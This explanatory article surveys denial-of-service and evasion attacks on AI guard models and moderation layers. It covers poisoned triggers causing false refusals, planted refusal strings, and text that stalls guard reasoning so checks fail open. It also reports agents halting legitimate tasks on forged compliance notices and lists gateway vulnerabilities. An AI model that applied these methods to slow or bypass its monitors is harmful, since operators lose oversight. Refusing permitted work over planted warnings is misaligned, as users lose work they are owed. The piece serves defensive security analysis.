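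According to the paper's introduction, 20 poisoned fine-tuning examples are enough to make ChatGPT deny 78% of user prompts, but that figure is for GPT-3.5 and also requires the trigger phrase in each request. Without the phrase, ten poisoned examples led to refusals of 57.4% of prompts. GPT-4o hardly changed. The researchers suggest that reasoning protects it, but GPT-4o doesn't ordinarily write out its reasoning before answering, so the cause remains unclear.

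### How much access the attacker needs

This kind of prompt injection requires the attacker to change text on the victim's side. Zhang and colleagues list several ways to do that: exploit a flaw in the user's software that allows writing to files, publish an attractive template that already contains the injected text, or take over one component of a system of agents. Their example is AnythingLLM, a framework for building applications on language models. A public register listed 46 vulnerabilities for it, most involving illegal access to files.

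Someone who can rewrite files on another person's computer can usually do worse things than trigger a filter, but this attack is harder to notice. A user who keeps getting refusals may assume the service is overcautious and not look for a fault, as they would if the software stopped working. Anyone who opens the template and notices the odd words can end the attack by deleting them. The attack is most worrying when many people copy one template from a public page and nobody reads it closely.

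To poison fine-tuning, an attacker needs access to the training data, for example through an insider or a dataset that the victim downloads. The attack harms only people who use the resulting model.

An attacker without the target filter's weights can develop the added text on a different filter and then try it on the target. Text developed on Llama Guard 3 made Llama Guard 2 block 65.8% of requests and the original Llama Guard block 27.8%, but GPT-4o blocked only 0.7%. Keeping a filter private therefore gives a company some protection. A company that installs a free guard model lacks this protection, because attackers can develop their text on a copy of the same model.

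Zhang and colleagues also tried two existing defences, both designed to stop harmful content from getting through. One makes random changes to the text to try to break the attacker's addition, which may be fragile. The other adds text tuned to counteract the attacker's. The defences lowered the attack's success rate, in some cases to about 40%, but made the filter too inaccurate for ordinary use. On unaltered text, its true positive rate fell below 30% and its false positive rate rose above 10%.

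### Why newer guard models still have triggers

A classifier can mistake a word for a sign of harm if the word occurs far more often in its harmful training examples. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that prompt injection filters had learned to label text "malicious" because of single words such as "ignore". Two advanced filters, including Meta's Prompt Guard, flagged a harmless sentence that contained the word. The same thing can happen when developers train a chatbot to refuse. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains that harmful training examples also contain harmless material, such as an ordinary event or a way of phrasing a question, and that the model learns to associate this material with refusal too. The harmless questions the model refused were closer to this material in its internal representation than the harmless questions it answered.

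The effect is smaller in recent guard models but hasn't gone away. *Safety Reconstructed* reports tests on harmless prompts that contain suspicious words. Granite Guardian flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.5% (four prompts), and WildGuard's rose from 0.9% to 2.7%. Google's ShieldGemma flagged none, but it missed many harmful texts in other tests. Nobody had tuned these prompts to trigger a particular filter, so an attacker who did would probably get higher rates.

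The strongest recent evidence comes from *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), in which Shi, Yin and colleagues slightly altered the pixels of harmless photographs so that a guard model would flag any request containing them. The attacker posts the pictures on a public site and waits for people to use them. This removes the main obstacle in Zhang's attack, because the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's computer.

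Shi and colleagues took photographs of everyday scenes and paired each with ten realistic requests, such as a request to edit the picture. They left out any request that the guard model flagged with the original photograph. After the researchers altered the photographs, the four guard models flagged between 75.6% and 85.9% of the requests. ShieldVLM, which reasons before giving a verdict, had slightly lower rates than the others. An attacker could also choose the type of violation flagged. The researchers got Llama Guard 3 Vision to flag about 80% of the altered images as violent crime or, with different changes, as sex-related crime. A service that acts against accounts after such flags could penalise someone for uploading a picture of a street.

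This attack also requires the attacker to know which guard model the target service runs and to have its weights, because pictures prepared for one model triggered another in at most 3.7% of cases. The changes alter brightness by at most 16 steps on a 255-step scale. Based on sample pictures and a similarity score, the researchers judge them imperceptible. Ordinary image processing did little to remove the effect. With a weaker version of the changes, the success rate on one set of photographs was 78.4%. Compressing the pictures reduced it to 71.2%, blurring to 67.0% and smoothing to 61.4%.

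### Triggers planted in documents

Many services search a collection of documents and add the best matches to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who can edit one of those documents, such as a public wiki page, can add text to the model's input without any access to the service. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) described "blocker" documents that make such a system refuse a particular question. The researchers tried to produce three kinds of response, one of which was a refusal on safety grounds.

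In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) built an attack entirely on safety refusals. They planted text that resembled an expected question, so that the search would find it, followed by a request the model would be sure to refuse. The simplest version required one planted text per question and a good guess at what users would ask, but no knowledge of the search software or the model.

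The results depended heavily on the questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions each require several facts, the simple version of the attack stopped between 65% and 97% of answers across eight models, including 79% for GPT-4. On Natural Questions and one other collection, it stopped only about a quarter of GPT-4's answers. The planted text reached GPT-4 for about 95% of the Natural Questions items, but the model usually answered anyway. HotpotQA may have been an easy target, because the system failed to answer 43% of its questions even without an attack. The researchers excluded those questions, but many of the remaining ones could have been close to failing too. The researchers also counted answers such as "I don't know" as successful attacks, so not every success was a safety refusal. All eight models are now old.

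Suo and colleagues tested several defences. Rewording the user's question and deleting duplicate documents didn't help, and retrieving more documents made the attack more effective. A check for improbable wording detected the planted texts because their two halves fitted together badly, but the researchers expect an attacker could avoid detection by writing a smoother transition.

Criminals already try this against security software. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes malicious programs that carry text on forbidden topics, in the hope that an AI scanner will refuse to read further. The legitimate user affected is the analyst, because a scanner that refuses may never reach the malicious code. WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET, reports a similar comment in a script by the hacking group UAC-0099. The comment does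 nothing when the script runs, so its only plausible purpose is to interfere with AI analysis. Neither source gives a success rate for these attempts. The trick can work only on systems that rely on a language model from the start, since conventional scanning methods don't depend on the text's topic.

### When caution helps the attacker

Agents can also refuse when no filter intervenes, and the effect of strictness is easiest to measure in these cases. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, planted a false notice in material that agents had to read for legitimate tasks. The notice declared an urgent compliance hold and forbade any action, but also said it came from an unverified outside source. Xiao then ran the same tasks with an added instruction to put caution first and stop at any sign of risk. The table gives the share of 51 tasks that an agent completed without the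 notice but not with it.

| Model | Usual instructions | Caution first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |

Gemini 3 Flash was the hardest model to mislead under the usual instructions but the easiest once it had been told to be careful. An operator who tested only ordinary tasks would not have noticed the change, because the model completed 96% of them under both sets of instructions. GPT-5.4's results are harder to interpret because the cautious instruction lowered its completion of ordinary tasks from 88% to 71% even without an attacker. Xiao ran most conditions only once per task and used GPT-5.4 to grade all the results, including its own. This makes the exact percentages uncertain, but it can hardly explain a rise from 5 tasks to 44.

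Xiao also told the agents to check a warning against official records before obeying it, and labelled each source as trusted or not. On 15 document tasks, Gemini and DeepSeek then completed all the work despite the false notice, and GPT-5.4 completed 73%, up from 33% under the cautious instruction. The improvement was smaller on publishing tasks, where GPT-5.4 rose from 31% to 38%. Forged trust labels had little effect on the document tasks because the agents could still consult the records, so the method depends on having records that an attacker can't change. Agents must also still stop for real risks, and a small test with confidential data on the publishing tasks gave mixed results. GPT-5.4 disclosed the data in three of seven cases, up from two, while Gemini's disclosures fell from four to one.

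### The names that ended ChatGPT conversations

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the chatbot couldn't write the name "David Mayer". It displayed an error and ended the conversation. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced the behaviour to a filter that checked the model's output against a fixed list of names. Users found five other blocked names, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor.

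The list probably began as a remedy for defamation. In 2023, Hood threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed other people's misconduct. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica infers that the name filter dates from then, though OpenAI didn't answer its questions. The names caused no trouble in OpenAI's service for developers, which suggests the filter was part of the ChatGPT product, not the model.

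If a filter ends a conversation whenever a certain word appears, anyone who knows the word can use it to end other people's conversations. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, added "David Mayer" in barely legible type to an image of a mathematical equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image, and a user who had missed the name would not have known why. Ars Technica pointed out that a website owner could also keep ChatGPT from processing a page by adding a name that triggers the filter. It reported no case of anyone using the names to harm another user.

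The filter caused problems for people who shared a blocked name even without an attacker. It matched only the letters of the name, so it blocked every David Mayer along with whichever one had prompted the entry. A teacher with a pupil of that name couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. *Incident 855* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harm involving AI, links to a *New York Times* article about one David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used the same name, and the professor spent his last years dealing with the consequences. Users also speculated about a link between the filter and David Mayer de Rothschild, but Ars Technica found no evidence for one.

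OpenAI told *The Guardian* that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. The company removed the block about a week after the first reports. The other five names were still on the list when *Ars Technica* published its article.

### The test string that stopped Claude

Anthropic deliberately created a string of characters that always triggered a refusal, so that developers could test their programs without writing something that broke the rules. From Claude 4 onwards, its safety classifiers could stop an answer while the model was still writing it, and developers needed to check that their programs could handle the interruption. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* published the string.

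The string also worked when someone other than the developer supplied it. If an agent read a web page, support ticket or file containing the string, Claude refused just as it did in a test. In *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, Frichette regards this as a risk in how applications handle outside text, not a flaw in Claude. That seems too generous to Anthropic, since prompt injection was a familiar problem and the company had published a trigger that any outsider could plant.

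Some people planted the string to defend themselves. The blogger Aphyr, tired of spam written by language models, put it on every page of his site, and a question about one of those pages then stopped a chat with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In his tests, the string worked only in text formatted as code, not in ordinary paragraphs. Claude also often read a stored copy of a page, so changes to the site took time to have any effect.

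*The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom), a Claude-based agent's account of its own failure, describes a more hostile use of the string. Someone left it on the agent's Wikipedia talk page, a discussion page that anyone with an account can edit, with the remark "well, it's time to test the claude killswitch". The session then ended every time the agent's scheduled task opened the page, and the agent's operator took twelve hours to find the cause. This is a single account with details that are hard to confirm, but the failure it describes fits Anthropic's documentation.

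The refusal persisted because a language model doesn't remember earlier messages, so the application sends the conversation so far with each new one. Once the string was in the saved history, it went back to Anthropic with every later message and triggered another refusal. Anthropic told developers to remove or change the offending turn before continuing. An application that didn't do so kept getting refusals, even if the attacker had since deleted the string from the web page. This probably explains why, in the agent's account, the failures continued after its operator stopped it from working on Wikipedia. They ended when he had the program replace the string before it reached the model and also cleared the saved context.

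The form of the refusal made diagnosis harder. It originally had no explanatory message, and Anthropic's server reported it as a successful response (HTTP status 200). Software that watches for errors therefore did not detect it, as the current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns. In a batch of requests, a refused one still counts as "succeeded". The agent's logs did record violations of the usage policy, but these suggested to the operator that the cause was something the agent had done, when it was something the agent had read.

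A refusal that software mistakes for a success can do more damage than an interruption. In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, Olejnik considers a company that uses a model to audit documents or source code. Someone who hides the kill-switch string in a submitted document stops the model before it has checked anything. If the company's software treats the stop as a normal end, the document passes without an audit, and the attacker has used a false positive to make the system fail open. Olejnik recommends recording such a document as "assessment incomplete" and checking it by another method.

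Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026, and the company's current documentation no longer includes the string. Refusals now come with a category and an explanation, and developers can have a refused request retried on another Claude model. Genuine refusals still recur until the application resets the conversation, so an attacker who plants text that the classifiers flag could cause the same kind of persistent failure, though less reliably.

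### Fixed and learned triggers

The name list and the test string were fixed triggers that worked the same way for everyone, so an attacker needed only the right characters, without any skill or a copy of the filter. Because the triggers were predictable, they were also easy to remove. An operator could search incoming text for the exact string, and OpenAI could delete a name from its list without changing how ChatGPT handled anything else.

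No one can remove a learned trigger, such as the short additions that blocked requests on Llama Guard 3, by deleting a single entry, because it results from the model's weights as a whole. Many combinations of words can have the same effect, so if an operator blocks one addition, the attacker can search for another. Developers can retrain the model, and *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* reports a training method that reduces unnecessary refusals while keeping the defence against harmful requests. But training doesn't remove triggers by default, as the rising attack success rates across three versions of Llama Guard show.

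Learned triggers are also hard to predict, even for researchers. Xiao described the same legal hold on a document in two ways, as an emphatic warning and as plain facts. DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped work in all seven document tasks with the warning and in none with the facts. In seven publishing tasks, the wording didn't change how often it stopped. This unpredictability gives operators some protection, because an attacker usually can't reuse one filter's trigger on another. But operators can't list the triggers in advance either. If they count refusals separately from errors, a sudden rise in refusals may be the first sign that someone has found a trigger.

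## Can a guard model be made to stall the system it protects?

In laboratory tests, an attacker can plant text that makes a guard model write far more reasoning than it needs, which delays everything that depends on its verdict. The guard may still reach the right verdict, so this attack differs from denial of service through false positives, which depends on a wrong one.

Agents are especially vulnerable to being stalled because their guard can run before every action. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues) describes a design in which the guard reads the web pages, files and messages the agent has read, some written by strangers, and the agent can't act until the guard finishes. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so ten times as much reasoning takes roughly ten times as much time and money.

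If a check normally takes s seconds, an attack slows it k times and a task involves n checked actions, the total wait is

wait = n·s·k

Zhou and colleagues measured a worst-case slowdown of 148 times, which would stretch a two-second check to almost five minutes. A tenfold slowdown, which is closer to their averages, would stretch it to 20 seconds. Over a task of 20 actions, that would increase the total wait from 40 seconds to nearly seven minutes.

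### Why the guard keeps reasoning

Many guard models that write out their reasoning go through a list of risk categories before giving a verdict. Zhou and colleagues planted text that looks like such an analysis and seems to ask for more of it. The guard adopts the structure and fills it in, as if the text were part of its own instructions. This is a form of prompt injection, but the attacker doesn't need to change the verdict.

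The researchers examined the internal workings of a guard model during these long runs. When the model chose its next word, it gave 9.6 times as much weight as usual to the headings it had already written, and its uncertainty about that word was about half the usual level. They conclude that the model had stopped assessing the case and was mechanically filling in a template, with each new heading prompting more text of the same kind.

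The researchers developed the planted text on one open guard model, TS-Guard, and tested it on that model and seven others, including small commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models' reasoning became 13 to 63 times as long as it was for harmless text of the same length, so the length of the planted text doesn't explain the effect. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the largest increase, at 40 to 63 times depending on the test, and GPT-4o-mini had one of the smaller ones, at 17 to 24 times. These figures are based on character counts, which should track token counts closely.

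The attack transferred to other models much better than Zhang and colleagues' false-positive triggers did. The stalling text is ordinary prose that any model able to follow written instructions can follow. Keeping a guard's weights and instructions secret therefore gives an operator little protection. The attacker still has to get an agent to read the text.

The new method lengthened the reasoning of Claude 3.5 Haiku, acting as the guard, by 27.7 times, while six earlier methods for making language models write too much lengthened it by at most 1.2 times. The earlier methods were designed for other targets, such as chatbots that an attacker queries directly, and Zhou and colleagues could only partly reproduce two of them. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well those methods work on their intended targets.

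### Delays in four agent systems

Zhou and colleagues then tested four complete agent systems assembled from public software and benchmark tasks. For each system, the table gives the increase over normal operation when text was planted where it had the largest effect. In the multi-agent system, the average increase was largest when the text was in a tool result, and the peak increase was largest when it was in a message between agents.

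| System | What increased | Average | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web agent | delay | 27.6 times | 131 times |
| Several agents working together | delay | 10.3 times | 148 times |
| Programming agent | reasoning tokens | 25.9 times | 36.3 times |
| Desktop agent | delay | 14.4 times (single figure) | – |

Average slowdowns were far smaller than the peaks. In the multi-agent system, the check with the 148-fold slowdown took 730.8 seconds, but checks on messages between agents were only 8 times slower on average. Token use averaged 12.3 times the normal level in healthcare tasks but only 1.3 times in legal tasks. Text planted in the user's own instructions had little effect, with an average slowdown of 1.6 times.

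The web agent's worst case was a checkout task on a test shop, in which 15 steps took almost 22 minutes. Text invisible to human visitors caused the delay. On average, the guard needed 35.3 seconds per step instead of 1.3, and the tokens it used per task rose from 793 to 31,203. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for its action classifier, so the company would pay for the extra tokens if an attack lengthened those checks.

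Two of the results are weaker than they look. For the programming agent, Zhou and colleagues report that text in a project's README file raised the time spent on checks from 138 seconds to over 59 minutes per task. The higher figure matches 138 seconds multiplied by 25.9, the average factor by which token use increased, so it looks like an estimate and not a timed run. Their results table also covers only three tasks for each place they planted text, although they describe an evaluation on 20. Their claim that the attack persists is easier to accept, because a README file stays in the project and every agent that works there later may read it.

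The desktop agent's guard, ShieldAgent, had been trained to give a short analysis and then stop. Planted text alone didn't overcome this training. The researchers got the 14.4-fold delay by also forcing the model to continue past its normal stopping point, which an outsider who can only plant text could not do. The result supports training guards to be brief more than it supports the claim that any web page can stall them.

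All four systems were laboratory deployments, and no attack of this kind on a live service appears to be on record.

### How one document delays other agents

Several agents often share one guard model because running a separate copy for each would be expensive. If the guard handles checks one at a time, a slow check delays every request behind it, including those from agents that never processed the poisoned document.

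Zhou and colleagues measured this kind of stalling in a system where a supervisor gave tasks to four worker agents that shared one guard. One poisoned worker occupied the guard for more than 12 minutes. The other workers waited between 113 and 146 seconds, and the system completed 23.3% less work in the same time. In another arrangement, one agent passed the contents of a single document to three specialists, which set off three long checks.

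The delay can outlast the slow check. Suppose a company has several hundred agents that together send 20 checks a minute to one guard, which needs two seconds for each and can therefore handle 30 a minute. If one check takes 296 seconds, about 99 others pile up behind it. The guard then works off the backlog at only 10 a minute, because new checks keep arriving. With S for the length of the slow check and u for the share of its capacity that the guard normally uses, the time until the queue is clear is

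recovery time = S / (1 − u)

Here u is two-thirds, so the disruption lasts almost 15 minutes. A guard that normally used only a third of its capacity would recover in about seven and a half minutes. Commercial services process many requests in parallel, so a single slow check does much less harm, but an attacker can plant more than one document.

### What a time limit does and doesn't solve

The obvious defence is to stop the guard after a fixed time or number of tokens. In the example above, a limit of ten seconds would reduce the disruption from 15 minutes to 30 seconds. But the limit may stop the guard before it reaches a verdict, and the operator then has to choose between allowing the unchecked content (failing open) and blocking it (failing closed).

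Zhou and colleagues tried both on the web agent, with a limit of 30 seconds and the same ten shopping tasks.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Delay per step | Guard tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 1.3 s | 793 |
| Attack, no time limit | 4 of 10 | 35.3 s | 31,203 |
| Attack, fail-open | 6 of 10 | 22.3 s | 2,409 |
| Attack, fail-closed | 3 of 10 | 57.5 s | 5,644 |

When the system failed open, the agent completed the checkout task in 11 steps, and the guard ran out of time on ten of them. The agent entered payment details and placed the order without a safety review. In the multi-agent system, a guard that had used up its tokens let through malicious content that it would normally have blocked. If τ is the share of checks that time out and m the guard's ordinary miss rate, a system that fails open has a miss rate under attack of

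miss rate = τ + (1 − τ)·m

When τ is 10/11, as in the checkout task, a guard that normally misses 10% of harmful actions would miss about 92%. An operator who knows only the normal miss rate would greatly overestimate how well the guard protects the system.

When the system failed closed, it blocked 34 of the agent's 55 actions, so the attacker still achieved a denial of service, through blocked actions instead of delay. The average delay of 57.5 seconds per step is longer than the time limit, perhaps because the agent tried again after a block. The count of blocked actions is firmer evidence than the differences in completed tasks, which are small enough to be chance because there were only ten tasks and the agent failed half of them even without an attack.

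Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins either way, but this treats two very different losses as equal. If the system fails closed, blocking actions when the guard stalls, a shop that plants stalling text on its own pages mainly loses sales, and the user can buy elsewhere. If it fails open, letting actions through, an agent may spend money or run a command that nobody has checked. Failing closed does more harm when the text sits in something many people depend on, such as a shared code project, because one malicious edit can stop all their agents.

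Systems usually avoid this choice by asking a person to decide, but people are poor substitutes for the guard. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. They stopped it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time once they had seen 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The company was making the case for its own product, and the testers might have been more careful with their own projects. Even so, an attacker who can push approvals back to a tired user may get nearly the same result as if the system failed open.

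Slow checks can also lead users to switch the guard off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that users frustrated by approval requests turn to a mode with no enforced limits. A guard that takes minutes to answer would give users the same reason to turn to that mode.

### Would a better guard help?

Zhou and colleagues argue that replacing the guard with a more capable model would make the system more vulnerable to the planted text, because the attack exploits a model's readiness to follow instructions, which increases with capability. They report that models with stronger reasoning produced longer loops.

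The results are mixed. In the web agent, the same text slowed GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't normally reason at length, by a factor of 27.6, but slowed the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by a factor of only 6.9. This is partly because a model that already writes a lot has less room for a large multiple, even if it ends up writing more in total. In the standalone tests, for example, Qwen3.5-9B produced the longest reasoning, at over 500,000 characters, although its 26-fold increase was moderate. The total matters more to an operator than the multiple because it determines the delay and the bill.

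The tests didn't include the largest commercial models of 2026, so it's unknown whether those would resist. Trębacz and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, found that more powerful models were better at both detecting risk and working out what the user wanted. An operator who chose a weak guard to avoid long reasoning would therefore give up some accuracy.

Filtering out the planted text beforehand didn't work either. An existing prompt-injection detector rated it almost certainly harmless, and checks for unnatural wording don't catch fluent prose.

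### How deployed systems handle a missing verdict

No vendor response or independent replication of the attack appears to have been published since June 2026. The vendors' documentation describes what their systems do when a check fails, which varies by company.

According to an earlier version of Microsoft's documentation, Azure OpenAI fails open, meaning that a request completes without filtering if the content filter is down or too slow. The response still has the status code for success, so developers can tell that filtering failed only by checking the filter results for an error message. Microsoft's filters are conventional classifiers that don't write out their reasoning, so an attack that prolongs reasoning shouldn't affect them, but an ordinary overload could also let requests through unfiltered.

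Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, appears to fail closed. *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026), a blog post, describes a timed-out review as a denial. OpenAI's *Auto-review* adds that Codex reports time-outs separately from denials and tells the agent that a time-out alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. Under attack, an agent that treated every time-out as a judgment that the action was unsafe would abandon safe plans. According to Anthropic, Claude Code displays an error when auto mode can't determine whether an action is safe, so the failure is at least visible.

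The systems also differ in how much planted text reaches the guard. OpenAI's reviewer reads relevant tool results, which could include a poisoned page, but it runs only when the agent asks to do something outside its sandbox, a restricted area in which it can work freely. In an internal example from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review. At that rate, if each check took 20 seconds under attack, a task of 200 actions would lose about five minutes, compared with 67 minutes if the guard checked every action. The reviewer also runs at a low reasoning setting, though this does not put a firm limit on how much it reasons.

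Zhou and colleagues compare Claude Code's auto mode to their programming agent, in which one model both does the work and rates the risk. But auto mode's classifier, as Anthropic describes it, is separate and receives no tool results, so text on a web page can't reach it directly. An agent that had already followed the text might still copy some of it into a command. Without tool results, the classifier also can't check whether an agent trying to delete a particular job looked up the job's name or invented it.

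Auto mode also limits when the classifier reasons. Its first stage answers with a single token, and only actions flagged there go to a second stage that reasons in writing. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones, while the two stages together flagged 0.4% and missed 17%. If the second stage stalled, the system could fall back on the first stage's answer. It would then block about one harmless action in twelve, which is much less disruptive than a complete stop.

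The extreme version of this approach is a guard that writes no reasoning, which leaves an attacker nothing to prolong. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) questions the common belief that step-by-step reasoning improves a guard's decisions and proposes a faster, lighter guard. By Anthropic's figures, its reasoning stage removed most of the false positives but let more dangerous actions through, so whether reasoning helps seems to depend on which error matters more.

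## What software flaws and sensitive records does a moderation layer add?

A moderation layer can have the same security flaws as any other software, and they matter more because the layer reads everything users send. Many companies run their filters in a gateway, a program that passes each request on to a model provider. The gateway often holds the company's keys to the provider's paid service. An attacker who takes over the gateway may be able to read private conversations, spend the company's money and switch the filters off without having to evade a classifier. Moderation also creates records that people can steal, such as flagged conversations and copies of identity documents.

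### A configuration file that could run code

Guardrails AI is a free framework for adding checks to AI applications written in Python. In 2024, a user who loaded a malicious configuration file into it could end up running an attacker's code. The flaw is publicly listed as CVE-2024-45858. Developers could describe the checks they wanted in an XML file, a common format for structured text, and the framework passed some values from that file to a Python function that executes text as code. The framework treated data as instructions, much as a guard model does under prompt injection. HiddenLayer's *Guardrails Vulnerability Report* (2024) suggests that a victim might find such a file recommended on a forum.

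OSV's *CVE-2024-45858* (2024), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, rates the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10. The attacker needed no account on the victim's machine but needed the victim to load the file. HiddenLayer first contacted the maintainers on 8 July 2024, and they released the fix, version 0.5.10, ten weeks later. The flaw affected versions 0.2.9 to 0.5.9 and is now a risk only to people still running one of them.

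### Flaws found in 2026

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of Guardrails AI, numbered 0.10.1, on PyPI, the site from which most Python developers install packages. As with poisoned fine-tuning data, the victims downloaded the harmful material themselves. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), the malicious version stole credentials and then used them to spread to every other package it could reach. The security company Gurucul, citing the maintainers' advisory, traces the attack to an employee's stolen access token for GitHub, which hosts the project's code.

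Security researchers spotted the malicious version within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project. In OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), the maintainers report no evidence that anyone took user data through their systems. However, the theft took place on the machines of people who installed the package. The maintainers advise those people to treat the machine as compromised and replace every credential on it.

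LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, connects applications to more than 100 model providers. Its administrators can write their own guardrails in Python and test them on the server, where a sandbox is supposed to contain the code. The security firm X41 D-Sec found that code could escape this sandbox and take control of the gateway. The sandbox searched the submitted code for forbidden names and, like other rule-based filters, could miss anything its rules didn't cover. The default installation ran the gateway as root, the account with full administrator rights, which increased the damage an attacker could do. According to OSV's *GHSA-wxxx-gvqv-xp7p* (2026), an attacker needed an administrator's credential in default configurations, so the danger comes mainly from insiders and people who have stolen one.

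GitLab's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026) describes a related mistake that came to light in July. LiteLLM checked custom code when an administrator tested a guardrail, but did not apply the same checks when someone created or updated one for live use. The original advisory scored this flaw at 2.1, but Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* scores it at 7.2 because a successful attack compromises the whole gateway process. The higher score seems right for an installation without a master key, where LiteLLM could treat any caller as an administrator.

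Attackers could exploit the most dangerous LiteLLM flaw of the year without a credential. To check a caller's key, the gateway inserted it into a database query, so an attacker could send a "key" that changed the query, a technique called SQL injection. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), the attacker could read the gateway's database, possibly modify it, and gain access to the credentials it manages. The flaw was in the gateway rather than in a guardrail, but a company that ran its guardrails through LiteLLM still exposed its provider keys.

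| Flaw | What the attacker needed | Severity | Safe version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious Guardrails AI release | a stolen employee token | 9.6 | 0.10.0 or 0.10.2 |
| LiteLLM sandbox escape | an administrator's credential | 8.8 | 1.83.11 |
| LiteLLM SQL injection | network access to the gateway | 9.3 | 1.83.7 |

The SQL injection's score, from OSV's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), uses a newer version of the severity scale than the other two scores. The sandbox escape scores 7.5 on the newer scale, which better reflects how much access the escape requires. At first, 0.10.0 was the only safe version of Guardrails AI, and Rapid7 also lists the later 0.10.2 as safe.

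### What a refusal reveals

A filter that works correctly can still reveal which of its checks blocked a request. Suppose a service runs a word list that takes 5 milliseconds, then a classifier that takes 50, then a guard model that takes 3 seconds. A refusal after about 5 milliseconds must come from the word list, and one after about 55 probably comes from the classifier. If a refusal interrupts a half-written answer, the request passed the input checks and an output check blocked the answer. Network delays blur any single measurement, but an outsider can repeat the request and average the times.

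Error messages can reveal a classifier's decisions more directly. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes what happened when classifiers flagged testers' prompts to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Developers who called the model from their own programs got an outright refusal. In Claude Code, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the program recorded the switch in a separate log entry. Testers on one benchmark could see that the system had flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology".

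A small calculation shows how much detail matters. A reply that reveals only whether the filter blocked a request gives an outsider at most one bit of information. If it also names one of thirteen categories, there are fourteen possible outcomes, and the maximum rises to

log₂ 14 ≈ 3.8 bits

Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) warn in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* that outsiders can use a guardrail's visible decisions to approximate its rules. In *Exposing the Guardrails*, Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) reverse-engineered the safety filters around DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. A numerical score can reveal more than a decision alone, because it also shows how close a text came to the threshold.

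An operator can hide the timing by holding every refusal until the slowest check would have finished. In the example, this adds little delay for legitimate users, because a request that passes must go through all three checks anyway. Hiding the reason for a refusal causes them more trouble, as it did for the agent's operator who spent hours tracing Claude's unexplained refusals. Naming a category, as Anthropic now does, seems a sensible compromise for most services. Users of a public chatbot have much less need for exact scores.

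### Why moderation leaves records

Operators keep flagged text so that reviewers can check the classifier's decision and investigators can look for repeated abuse. Anthropic's policies for consumers and business customers allow it to keep flagged chats for up to two years and classifier scores for up to seven. Because an automated flag triggers this retention, Anthropic can also keep harmless chats that the classifier flagged by mistake.

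The number of records a service holds is roughly

records held = records added per day × days kept

If the service in the earlier base-rate example received its million requests every day and kept the flagged ones for two years, it would hold about 3.7 million flagged requests, of which only about 69,000 would be harmful. A thief who stole these records would also get the harmless requests.

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic also kept all Claude Fable 5 prompts and answers for 30 days, including those that nothing had flagged. The requirement affected organisations that had zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing them. Nothing changed for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already stored their chats.

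Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company stores text because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one works, and an espionage campaign may look harmless in any single message. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored text. Only a small group of approved reviewers can open it, for example after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

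The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, still declined to run its verified evaluations on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored its secret test questions. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had trouble adopting them.

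In August, OpenAI previewed a different approach in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Its Private Safety Processing system is meant to detect misuse across related interactions without OpenAI keeping any prompts or answers. The system would send the company only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

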